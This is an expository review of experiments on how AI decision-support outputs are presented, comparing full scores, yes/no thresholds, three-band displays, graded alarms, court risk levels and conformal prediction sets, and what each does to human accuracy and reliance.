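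The 4-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be under 1 point or over 7. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduces the estimate to 2.9 points. In *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, their registration of the trial, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024) planned for 300 participants, twice as many as took part. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed rather than freelance or survey platforms, the difference was again 4 points but no longer significant at the usual 5% level, and with the adjustment it was only 1.8. However, the yes or no at 50% beat the full score in all five blocks of the experiment, so the order of the conditions doesn't explain the result. MIT Sloan's staff page *Ruru Hoong* lists a version of the paper from September 2025, two months after the one with these figures.

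Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no benefit from coarsening the AI's output in a fact-checking experiment, so the result may not apply to other tasks or to people without professional experience.

Specialists also worked slightly faster with a yes or no. With the 50% threshold, they took about 43 seconds per application, roughly 3 seconds less than with the full score. When they could choose an output for some final decisions, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a yes or no and 35 chose no AI. Those who chose a yes or no were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus for it. Oddly, those who chose the full score would have given up more for a yes or no (3.1 cents) than for the score (2.5 cents). Specialists were not especially good at choosing what worked for them. Half of those who had been most accurate with one of the yes-or-no outputs chose the full score.

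### Better decisions through more influence

The specialists in this experiment gave the AI too little weight, and the yes or no improved their decisions by making them follow the AI more. The results are therefore not evidence that a yes or no protects people from relying too much on an AI.

The AI had all the application information that the specialists saw, and used it better. Once the AI's score was known, a specialist's own estimate did not help predict repayment. The best policy was to approve every applicant who scored above 50% and decline everyone else, which would have been right 82% of the time. Specialists who saw a yes or no based on that cutoff could have matched this accuracy by always following it. They were right only 74% of the time because they often overrode it and were usually wrong when they did.

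A yes or no can reduce neglect because specialists can't tell weak scores from strong ones. A specialist who doubts an applicant may not be moved by a score of 51%. If she sees only "above 50%", the score could be anything from 51% to 99%, so the message is more persuasive than 51% would have been. The gains were largest when the AI's score was between 34% and 66%, where this effect should matter most. In that range, specialists were right 66% of the time when they saw only whether the score was above 50%, compared with 58% when they saw the full score and 61% with no AI. They tended to follow the yes or no when their own estimate of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and to ignore it outside that range.

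People may neglect the AI's score for more than one reason. Dreyfuss and Hoong simulate a person who treats the score and her own reading as independent, although both draw largely on the same facts. She counts those facts twice and gives her own view too much weight. This error, called correlation neglect, leads to much the same decisions as a low α, and a threshold of 50% corrects many of them. But in the experiment, a separate test of correlation neglect did not predict who benefited.

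Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but a yes-or-no output with a 50% cutoff raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by only 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong link this to earlier findings that men are more willing to adopt AI. Less experienced specialists also gained more. Both patterns are consistent with the benefit coming from greater reliance on the AI, though neither proves it.

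Dreyfuss and Hoong also tried to identify people prone to automation bias. Each participant estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective if a human inspector had flagged it, and the chance if an equally accurate AI had flagged it. A higher estimate for the AI indicated automation bias. The 36 participants who showed the most bias were 2.7 points more accurate with the full score than with the yes or no, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The other 113 were 4.4 points less accurate with the full score.

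This experiment does not support the model's strongest result, that a yes-or-no answer can fully correct automation bias. It could hardly have done so, because nobody could rely too much on an AI that was always the better guide.

### Information that the AI lacks

Loan officers often know something that the AI doesn't. Liu's *The Value of Man in AI + Man* discusses a study of small-business lending in which officers' written comments covered matters such as business prospects, family support, referrals and explanations for lawsuits or cash-flow problems. When people have such information, getting them to follow an AI more often is riskier, and the full score is more useful.

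Suppose an officer learns that an applicant has just lost his job, which is three times as common among people who default as among people who repay. If the AI hasn't taken this into account, she should divide its odds of repayment by three. A score of 55% then falls to about 29%, so she should decline, while a score of 95% falls only to about 86%, so she should approve. If the AI shows only "yes" for scores above 50%, she can't tell these cases apart, and she will make the wrong decision in one of them whether she follows the message or overrides it.

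ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University that supports the same conclusion. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender's instructions encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically rather than accept them automatically. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, however, more scepticism would have made the decisions worse. How much an AI should influence a decision depends on what the person can contribute, and reducing a score to yes or no removes some of the detail they need to contribute it.

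### Beliefs after a bare recommendation

Grether's formula gives each person a single α, as if she always gave the AI's evidence too much weight or always too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a more complicated pattern. The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the messages people receive, in this case an AI that participants knew little about.

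The 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each one, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's message ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate. They never saw the AI's score. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates, and participants left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of them.

The messages raised participants' accuracy from 61.8% to 66.2%, much less than they could have, since the AI's accuracy was 76.3%. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. About half of the participants knew how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right for people over and under 21, but this made no meaningful difference to how they revised their estimates. Kovach and colleagues point to an earlier study in which radiologists also gave an AI too little weight, even though they saw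 exact probabilities rather than bare recommendations.

Participants changed their estimates a lot if they had been sure of the opposite of what the message said, but hardly at all if they were already fairly sure of what it said. When the AI disagreed with participants who put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. It rose by only about 8 percentage points for those who started between 40% and 50%.

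This is hard to reconcile with a single α. The "over 21" message was 2.75 times as common for people over 21 as for people under 21. If a participant's own reading of a photograph was independent of the AI's, this message should have raised an estimate from 2.5% to about 6.6%, or from 45% to about 69%. By a rough calculation, the average changes in estimates imply an α of nearly 3 (automation bias) for the near-certain participants and about 0.3 (automation neglect) for the undecided ones.

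An extended version of Grether's formula, with separate powers for the person's own view and the AI's evidence, indicates neglect overall. Its power is 0.51 for the AI's evidence and 0.78 for the person's own view. But it captured only 42% of the predictable variation in how people revised their beliefs. A simpler rule captured 91%. By this rule, people first check whether their belief already fits the message. If they are told "more likely over 21" and already think so, they change nothing. If they don't, they move part of the way to 50%, the lowest probability that fits:

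new estimate = 0.44 × old estimate + 0.56 × 50%

For someone who starts at 2.5%, this gives about 29%, close to the 31.8% that Kovach and colleagues observed. The rule does not describe everyone well. They found that for about 38% of participants, the extended formula made better predictions than even a more flexible version of the rule.

Under the simple rule, a message can raise a doubter's estimate substantially without taking it past 50%, so it doesn't change a decision that requires an estimate above 50%. The flexible version lets people treat "more likely over 21" as meaning at least 68%, for example. With its average estimates, a doubter who starts above about 37% ends up above 50%. This may help explain why such large changes in belief added so little accuracy.

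This raises doubts about the assumption that people treat a merged message as an average of the scores behind it, though it doesn't contradict Dreyfuss and Hoong's general proof, which allows many kinds of bias. If people instead move towards the nearest belief that fits the message, they respond to the edge of the range and ignore the scores inside it. Kovach and colleagues had no condition with scores, so their data can't show which of these people do.

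### Setting the threshold

If people respond to the edge of the range, whoever sets the threshold decides both which message they see and what number they move towards. "Above 70%" would raise a doubter's estimate more than "above 50%", much as a higher anchor would.

In the loan experiment, average accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 73.8% depending on the threshold, even though the AI, the specialists and the pool of applications were the same in all three yes-or-no conditions. The specialists took the threshold into account, and when it was high they approved more of the applicants with a "yes" and declined fewer of those with a "no". They could do this because the researchers had told them the threshold. If a bank lowered it from 50% to 30% without telling its loan officers, they would see "yes" for many weaker applicants and have no reason to discount it.

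Categories can affect people even when the exact figure is available. Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2026), in *Coarse categories in a complex world*, found that share prices respond strongly to small differences in company earnings near a threshold between categories, and weakly to differences further away. The pattern is stronger for companies that are hard to value, and experiments with individual investors suggest that the difficulty itself is a cause. A cut-off may therefore have the most influence in the cases where people most need help.

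No threshold is neutral, because the formula for the AI-only boundary depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the experiment, equal bonuses made the two kinds equally bad. Many specialists who wanted a yes or no still asked for a threshold above 50%, possibly because lenders train them to pick out clearly good applicants. A bank that earns its fees upfront and sells its loans might prefer a threshold well below 50%, while a regulator worried about defaults might want one well above it. Both could use the same accurate scores, and the officer would see only the resulting yes or no.

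A recommendation can also change the consequences of a decision for the person making it. The US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac run automated systems that sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". Dreyfuss and Hoong note that these recommendations affect how easily a lender can sell the loan to the two companies. A lender might therefore follow a recommendation it disagrees with because the loan would be easier to sell, and not because of any information the recommendation contains.

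The adviser may also care about what the human does next. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that shares the cost of errors with a human decision-maker, who can pay for a closer review before acting. The provider does best by designing its advice around the beliefs at which the human starts or stops a review. This can mean giving the same advice in cases that would otherwise call for opposite actions.

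Dreyfuss and Hoong also propose a separate threshold for each officer. They used the experiment's data to estimate how each specialist would respond to each threshold. Their model would keep the threshold at 50% for 55% of specialists, raise it to 70% for 30% of them and lower it to 30% for the other 15%, and it predicts an extra 2.5 points of accuracy. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a trial with 200 to 300 loan staff to test this kind of personalisation, in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*. The method needs a record of how each person responds to each kind of message, which a bank could also use to find the threshold that makes an officer approve the most loans.

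## How many levels to show: three bands against the full score

Many systems sort their scores into a few bands, such as red, yellow and green, which give more detail than a yes or no but less than a percentage. Three bands carry at most 1.6 bits of information, compared with 6.7 for a whole-number percentage. In the main experiment on this choice, people were about as accurate with three bands as with the full score.

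### Why more information can hurt

The statistician David Blackwell's 1953 work on comparing sources of information implies that a rational decision-maker never loses by seeing more. Someone who sees a score of 83% can work out its band and then do whatever she would have done with the band alone. This is why the full score was best for the unbiased officer in Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan model. Showing only the band can improve decisions only if people make mistakes with the score or put in less effort when they see it.

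Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a sensible person who has information of her own can fail to use a score perfectly, even if the score is calibrated. A calibrated score is right on average, but it can still be wrong for the cases she doubts.

Suppose a system scores some diagnoses at 60% and others at 80%, and both scores are calibrated overall. A doctor doubts half of the diagnoses scored at 60%. Of the ones she doubts, 55% are correct, compared with 65% of the ones she doesn't. She doubts 30% of the diagnoses scored at 80%, and 45% of those are correct, compared with 95% of the rest. So when she has doubts, she should accept a diagnosis scored at 60% and reject one scored at 80%, but hardly anyone would discover such a rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose adjusting the scores to the person's confidence,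 so that a higher score never indicates a less likely diagnosis. This requires recording her confidence before she sees the score.

### Accuracy at each score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a way to predict how well any set of bands will work, using data from people who saw the full score. The paper measures V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after learning that the AI's calibrated probability is x. For a band, x is the average score of the cases in it. The method assumes that nothing else about the band matters, so a message of "70%" must lead to the same accuracy whether every case in the band scored 70%, or half scored 50% and half 90%.

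For example, suppose a rational fact-checker's own research gives the right answer 70% of the time, regardless of the AI's score. When the AI puts the probability that a statement is true between 30% and 70%, she does best to trust her research. Outside that range, she does best to follow the AI. Her accuracy is therefore

V(x) = max(x, 1 − x, 0.7).

If half of the statements score 50% and half score 90%, she gets 70% of the first group right and 90% of the second, or 80% overall. If the system merges the two groups, she sees 70% every time and is right 70% of the time, which is 10 points lower.

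Merging can never help if V is convex, which means that for any two scores a and b, and any share λ between 0 and 1,

V(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λV(a) + (1 − λ)V(b).

The left side is her accuracy when the system merges the scores, and the right side is her average accuracy when it keeps them apart.

Merging scores does not always make her less accurate. If half of the statements score 75% and half 95%, she follows the AI on all of them and is right 85% of the time, whether or not the two scores are merged. On a graph, her V consists of three straight lines that meet at 30% and 70%, so three bands with cut-offs at those points would serve her as well as the full score.

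Other shapes of V favour merging. Suppose a less diligent fact-checker researches statements scored 50%, but goes along with the AI without research at 40% or 60%. At those two scores, she is right 60% of the time. If they are equally common and the system merges them into 50%, she does the research and is right 70% of the time. Yang's model of costly review leads to merged advice for a similar reason.

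Merging can also help people who distrust very confident scores. Suppose someone always follows the AI when its score is 70% or 85%, but overrides it a tenth of the time when its score is 100%. If scores of 70% and 100% are equally common, she is right 80% of the time when she sees them separately, and 85% of the time when the system merges them into a single score of 85%.

### The fact-checking experiment

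To find out which shape V has in practice, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and, for each one, saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time (July 2024). GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and saw the truth after each judgment.

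V was roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. When the AI's score was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time. But when the score was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. These differences almost cancelled out, so overall participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%.

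Agarwal and colleagues used these data to calculate the best cut-offs for three bands, which were 40% and 68%. They then tested their predictions on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements in each of five conditions, in random order.

| Output | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Three bands | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
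| AI decides confident cases, people see the full score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The bands led the full score by 0.2 points. The standard error was about half a point, so the true difference is probably no more than about a point in either direction. If we count only the first condition each participant saw, the bands led by 2.2 points, but chance could explain that gap. Participants' estimates of the probability that each statement was true were about as accurate with the bands as with the full score. In this task, three levels gave all the measurable benefit of showing people the AI's scores.

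The most accurate design let the AI decide whenever its score was below 33% or above 69%. It was about as accurate when people decided the remaining cases without seeing the AI's score.

The method underestimated how accurate people would be without AI by 1.6 points. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI was sure about were also somewhat easier for people. The method doesn't account for this because it assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the average score. The error was small, and the predictions for the three bands were close to the measured results.

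Agarwal and colleagues showed each band as its average probability (24%, 57% or 81%) to avoid any effect of wording, so participants still had a number to anchor on. The experiment is good evidence about using fewer numbers, but not about labels such as "likely false" or "high risk". A label that names a range, such as "above 68%", might also pull people towards the edge of the range, as the messages about faces seemed to do.

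### Less work when the AI is sure

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the score was 50%. This kind of response could make V non-convex, and so make coarsening worthwhile, but it was too weak to do so in this experiment.

One reason is that the average loss of effort was much smaller than 40%. Participants spent 44.6 seconds on each statement with the full score and 48.3 seconds without AI. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often participants' own research would have given the right answer. Showing the full score reduced this by only 0.1 points on average. The reduction was 2.7 points for statements that the AI scored below 25%. Those statements were rare, though, and following the AI on them was usually right.

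Showing three bands instead of the full score did not restore participants' effort. They took almost exactly as long with either, possibly because 24% and 81% still seemed confident enough to discourage research. A designer who wants people to keep checking would probably have to merge confident scores with uncertain ones, which discards much more information.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and recruiters were more accurate with a less precise AI. It is therefore risky to assume that the full score is at least as good in every setting.

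### The format that people follow most

Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation for a designer who wants people to agree with the AI as often as possible, whether it is right or wrong. The best format for that purpose has two messages, one for scores up to 52% and one for scores of 53% or more. They did not test this format on participants, but the calculation uses the same data that supported showing the full score when the goal was accuracy.

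The two aims of coarsening conflict here. If people were wary of this AI, showing them only a yes or no would be the wrong way to protect them from it, because they would follow it more. This effect fits the loan experiment, where a yes or no improved decisions by making people follow the AI more.

A designer could also try to gain influence by exaggerating the AI's scores. Agarwal and colleagues considered a policy that reports every score of 75% or more as 100%, and every score of 32% or less as 0%. If participants took these numbers at face value, they would be right 74.7% of the time, because they would follow the AI in cases where it is usually more accurate than they are. Once they learned what the numbers meant, their accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the accuracy predicted for showing the true full score, because the exaggeration would then only hide information from them.

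### Loans and fact-checks compared

Coarsening helped the loan specialists but made almost no difference to the fact-checkers. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Loans | Fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 150 loan specialists | 2,000 members of the public |
| Useful information the AI lacked | None | Results of web searches |
| Coarser output | "Above" or "below" 50% | Average probability of one of three bands |
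| Main assumption of the theory | A higher score never lowers a person's estimate | Accuracy depends only on the average score in a band |
| Change in accuracy from coarsening | +4.0 points | +0.2 points |

The most important difference is probably what people knew. The loan specialists had nothing to add to the AI's score, so they gained from following it more. The fact-checkers could add something when the AI was unsure. They could still recognize those cases from the middle band, shown as 57%, but a yes-or-no answer would have hidden them.

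The theories also suit different situations. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that Agarwal and colleagues' assumption fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. For example, a fact-checker whose own view always matches the AI's score can only guess when the score is 50%. But if the system merged scores of 0% and 100% into a message of "50%", she would be right every time, because she would know from her own view which score it was. Her accuracy differs even though the average score is 50% in both cases. The overlap was small for the fact-checkers, whose unaided estimates correlated with the AI's scores at only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. It was complete for the loan specialists, so the method might have given poor predictions for them.

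Professionals and amateurs may also make different mistakes. The fact-checkers were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In the extended version of Grether's formula, their power was 0.8 for the AI's evidence and 1.6 for their own. Radiologists in an earlier study had powers of 0.26 and 0.87. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. They estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight the fact-checkers gave to the AI would add only 0.1.

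Neither team varied these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because the loan result was not very precise.

A better AI would make fact-checking more like the loan task. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, with web access. The model judged 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. People who saw its full score would judge only 83.0% correctly, because they would still override it too often. These figures depend on V staying the same for the new model. That assumption is less safe than it was for GPT-4o, since a model that searches the web finds much of what the participants would have found.

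### Where to put the cut-offs

If a system can use only a few bands, their position matters. Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023), in *Coarse Information Design*, worked out the best cut-offs when V is convex and the number of messages has a fixed limit. Merging scores then only does harm, and the aim is to keep that harm small. They found that bands should be narrow where cases are common and where V bends sharply, because small differences between those scores change what people achieve.

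More exactly, let x_k be the average score in band k, and let V″ be the curvature of V, a measure of how sharply it bends. The best cut-off between band k and the next one is

s_k = ∫ s V″(s) ds / ∫ V″(s) ds,

with both integrals running from x_k to x_(k+1). The cut-off is thus an average of the scores between the two bands' averages, weighted by the curvature. For the rational fact-checker whose research was right 70% of the time, V bends only at 30% and 70%, so the cut-offs belong there. For someone whose research was right 90% of the time, they would be at 10% and 90%. Equal bands of 0–33%, 34–66% and 67–100% look neutral, but they suit neither person exactly.

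Izumo (2025), in *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions*, measures the loss without looking at decisions. The measure compares the real distribution of scores with the one a reader would get by spreading each band's cases evenly across it. The loss is zero only if scores are evenly spread within each band. This is useful for judging how well bands describe a whole group, but it is a poor guide to individual cases. If a system's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, reporting only pass or fail would count as no loss, although readers could not tell a 51 from a 99.

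### Alarms with more than two levels

Engineers faced the same choice with alarms long before AI decision support became common. A two-state alarm is either on or off. Designers usually set it to go off easily so that it misses few real problems, but this causes many false alarms, and people learn to ignore it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, adds levels such as a yellow warning for "possibly" and a red alarm for "almost certainly".

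*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with two, three and four states. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students decided whether to repair containers while doing sums for another task. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three systems were equally good at detecting faults, and each gave 68 alerts. The students knew how often each kind of alert was right but had no way to check a container themselves.

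| System | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts acted on | Wrong decisions implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Red 43% | 38 of 68 | 35 |
| Three states | Red 88%, yellow 29% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 22 |
| Four states | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 18 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures. It assumes that students could do no better than chance when choosing which alerts of the same colour to act on. It matches the reported ranking, in which the four-state system led to the fewest wrong decisions and the two-state system to the most.

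The total number of alerts that students acted on did not differ significantly between the systems. The graded alarms improved decisions by directing students' responses to the right alerts. In an earlier study with the same kind of task, people acted on about 70% of two-state alarms. With three states, they acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings, or 47% of all alerts. The more detailed output had less overall influence in that study, contrary to the expectation that coarser output would limit influence.

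The improvement came from students making fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed, the more dangerous error, did not fall significantly.

It is also doubtful that the number of levels was the cause. Both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so the best policy was to act only on alerts that were right at least half the time. Someone who did this would make about 17 wrong decisions with either graded system, so the fourth level would not help a perfect decision-maker. It helped the students because it stopped them from acting on weak warnings. Someone who followed a two-state alarm that went off only for the red and amber cases would make the same number of errors.

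Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested such an alarm. Both a four-state alarm and a stricter two-state alarm helped people tell real problems from false ones better than an easily triggered two-state alarm did. People missed the fewest problems with the stricter two-state alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more than the others did. They apparently took it seriously because it was usually right. As in the loan experiment, a well-placed threshold made a yes-or-no output much more useful.

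Other studies found less benefit from extra levels. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while watching for nearby traffic. They complied less as false alerts became more common, but a three-level alert was no better than a two-level one. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people check whether an alarm was real, and graded alarms showed no advantage when checking became more demanding. Extra levels seem to help most when a two-state alarm has a badly chosen threshold and people have no other information about whether an alarm is real.

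### Risk bands in courts

Some courts in the United States use tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. Several of these tools report risk in coarse levels. Agarwal and colleagues name the Pre-Trial Risk Assessment and the Release Conditions Matrix of the Public Safety Assessment, and Dreyfuss and Hoong mention a scale from 1 to 6. A six-level scale can carry up to 2.6 bits, which is more than enough by the standard of the fact-checking experiment.

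There seems to be no published experiment that presents the same predictions to judges both as bands and as percentages. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite research in which algorithmic risk assessments did not improve sentencing, but we can't tell from this whether the format was the reason.

The fact-checking result may not apply directly to judges, because participants in that experiment saw the average probability for each band, while a judge may see only a level. Suppose 30% of defendants at level 6 miss a hearing. A judge who hears "6 out of 6" or "high risk" might easily imagine a figure well above 50%, and would then detain people she would have released if she had seen "30%". The label would influence her more than its information warrants, even though it contains less information than the percentage.

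The fact-checkers also lost the same amount for each kind of mistake. A judge might consider one kind worse, and so think detention justified at a risk well below or well above 50%, which would change the best cut-offs. If level 4 covers risks from 15% to 25% and she would detain someone at 20%, she can't tell from the level whether a defendant's risk is above or below her threshold. Printing the observed rate beside each level would correct a mistaken idea of what "high risk" means, but it would not help her separate the defendants within level 4.

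## Unordered sets in place of rankings

A system can show several options without revealing which one scored highest, so people can't accept an answer just because it ranked first. But the system still determines which options people see, and leaving an option out can affect a decision more than ranking it last. In the main experiments, sets made people more accurate by steering them away from options the AI had ruled out, which is evidence that the AI's influence was useful but not that sets reduced it.

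### What order does

The best-known experiments on ranking order concern search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, who read about election candidates on a mock search engine. All participants could reach the same web pages, but the top-ranked pages favoured different candidates for different groups. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

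In 2017 Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the test with 3,600 people from 39 countries. The number who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 39%, close to the 37% in a comparable earlier experiment. This is a relative change, so if 50 people in 100 supported the candidate beforehand, about 70 would afterwards. A warning about the bias cut the rise to 22%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14%. Warnings evidently help more against biased rankings than against anchoring, but the effect disappeared only when the results alternated between pages that favoured each candidate.

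Order probably influences choices partly by directing attention. Raluca Ursu (2018) studied hotel searches on Expedia in which the site had ranked the hotels at random. A hotel's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it once they had looked. If order works mainly this way, it should matter less for four diagnoses that a doctor can read at a glance than for a long page of hotels.

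People still favour the first item in a shuffled list, but chance decides which item that is. Suppose some readers always take the first of four diagnoses, one of which is right. If an honest system ranks the list and its top choice is right 70% of the time, so are these readers. If the system shuffles the list, they are right only 25% of the time. But if someone has deliberately put a wrong diagnosis at the top, all of these readers will take it from the ranked list, and only a quarter will take it from a shuffled one. A fixed order, such as alphabetical, is no better than shuffling for these readers, and it favours the same options every time.

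Offering several options is also not enough to protect people from an AI's mistakes. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people match targets with military units in a simulation. Three of the computer aids proposed decisions, ranging from a list of options to a single recommendation, and a fourth only organised the relevant information. When the more reliable versions made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more with each of the three aids that proposed decisions than with the one that organised information. When the less reliable versions made a mistake, accuracy fell with every kind of aid.

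### How a prediction set is built

The simplest way to choose a set is to always list the three highest-scoring options, but then an easy case looks the same as a hard one. Conformal prediction instead varies the size of the set and guarantees how often it will contain the right answer.

Suppose a hospital has 19 past patients whose records the model has never seen, and knows what each of them had. For each patient, it looks up the percentage that the model gave to the diagnosis that proved right. From highest to lowest, the results are

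97, 95, 94, 91, 90, 88, 86, 83, 80, 76, 71, 66, 60, 52, 41, 30, 17, 5, 2.

The hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, so it uses the 18th number, 5%, as its cut-off. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that scores 5% or more, in alphabetical order.

| Patient | Pneumonia | Clot | Heart failure | Lung cancer | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
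| Earlier example | 83% | 10% | 4% | 3% | Clot, pneumonia |
| Clear case | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | Pneumonia |
| Unclear case | 38% | 31% | 22% | 9% | All four |

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient is similar to the old ones, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places among theirs. In 18 of those 20 places, it is at or above the cut-off, so the set includes her true diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

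Pr[the set contains the right answer] ≥ 1 − α.

This works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, as those from neural networks often are. Bad scores lead to larger sets, but the guarantee still holds as long as old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the hospital starts treating a different kind of patient, it needs a new cut-off.

### Fixed and variable sets

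*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested these sets on 450 people in three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in an online comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's top three answers and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers chose the cut-offs so that both kinds of set would contain the right answer about equally often. Neither display showed the AI's scores or ranking.

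| Task | Possible answers | AI's top answer right | Average size of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns show how much more accurate people were with conformal sets, in standard deviations. All six differences were statistically significant. For emotions and names, people were also more accurate with sets of three than with no help, but the difference for objects could have been due to chance. Neither kind of set consistently made people faster.

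For emotions, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with sets of three. Cresswell and colleagues then tested another 50 people with conformal sets that had the same target coverage but were slightly larger, averaging 2.77 answers. These participants were right 56.9% of the time. At any given set size, people were about as accurate as before, but the new version produced fewer single-answer sets, which were the easiest to use.

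These results favour sets of varying size over sets of fixed size. They do not show that hiding the order helps, because no participant saw a ranked list. Hiding the order may have reduced accuracy. On the emotions task, the AI's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, and participants would have done better to accept it every time. But they could identify it only when the set contained a single answer. On the names task, the AI alone was also more accurate than people using sets. On the objects task, people were more accurate than the AI even without help.

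Participants chose an answer from the set between 92% and 99% of the time. These figures do not measure the set's influence, because many participants would have given one of those answers anyway. The screen showed how likely the set was to contain the right answer, and people with conformal sets chose from them at almost exactly that rate. When Cresswell and colleagues switched the objects task to a weaker AI, whose sets missed the right answer about a fifth of the time, people chose from the sets less often, again at close to the stated rate. The stated percentage may therefore affect how much people rely on a set. If so, a system's owner could gain influence by overstating it, although the experiment did not test this.

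Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one answer. Such a set is a fairly strong recommendation, because it implies that the AI has ruled out every other answer. An AI's mistakes can also influence people through a set. For several kinds of object that the AI recognised poorly, including bandages, batteries and buckets, people who saw its sets tended to do worse than people who had no help.

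### Strict and lenient systems

Cresswell and colleagues' system was lenient, meaning that people could choose an answer outside the set. A strict system doesn't allow this. If the right answer is missing, the person will certainly be wrong, so the accuracy of a strict system is

accuracy = Pr[set contains the right answer] × Pr[person picks it, given that it is there].

Smaller sets are less likely to include the right answer, but when they do, people are usually more likely to choose it. For example, suppose large sets include the right answer 98% of the time, and people then choose it 82% of the time. Suppose these figures are 93% and 91% for medium sets, and 80% and 97% for small sets. Multiplying each pair gives accuracies of about 80%, 85% and 78%, so the medium sets are best. A set that almost always includes the right answer can be too long to be much help.

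*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict and a lenient version of a system that gives people a set of possible answers. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the set. In the lenient version, the instructions encouraged them to choose from the set, but they could also select "Other" and give a different answer. The experiment collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI was right 84.8%.

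The strict version led to higher accuracy than the lenient one at every cut-off that gave competitive results. With the lenient version, people sometimes found the right answer when it was not in the set, but more often they answered wrongly when the set contained the right answer. This comparison does not fully explain the result, because some of those wrong answers may have come from inside the set, which a strict system would also have allowed.

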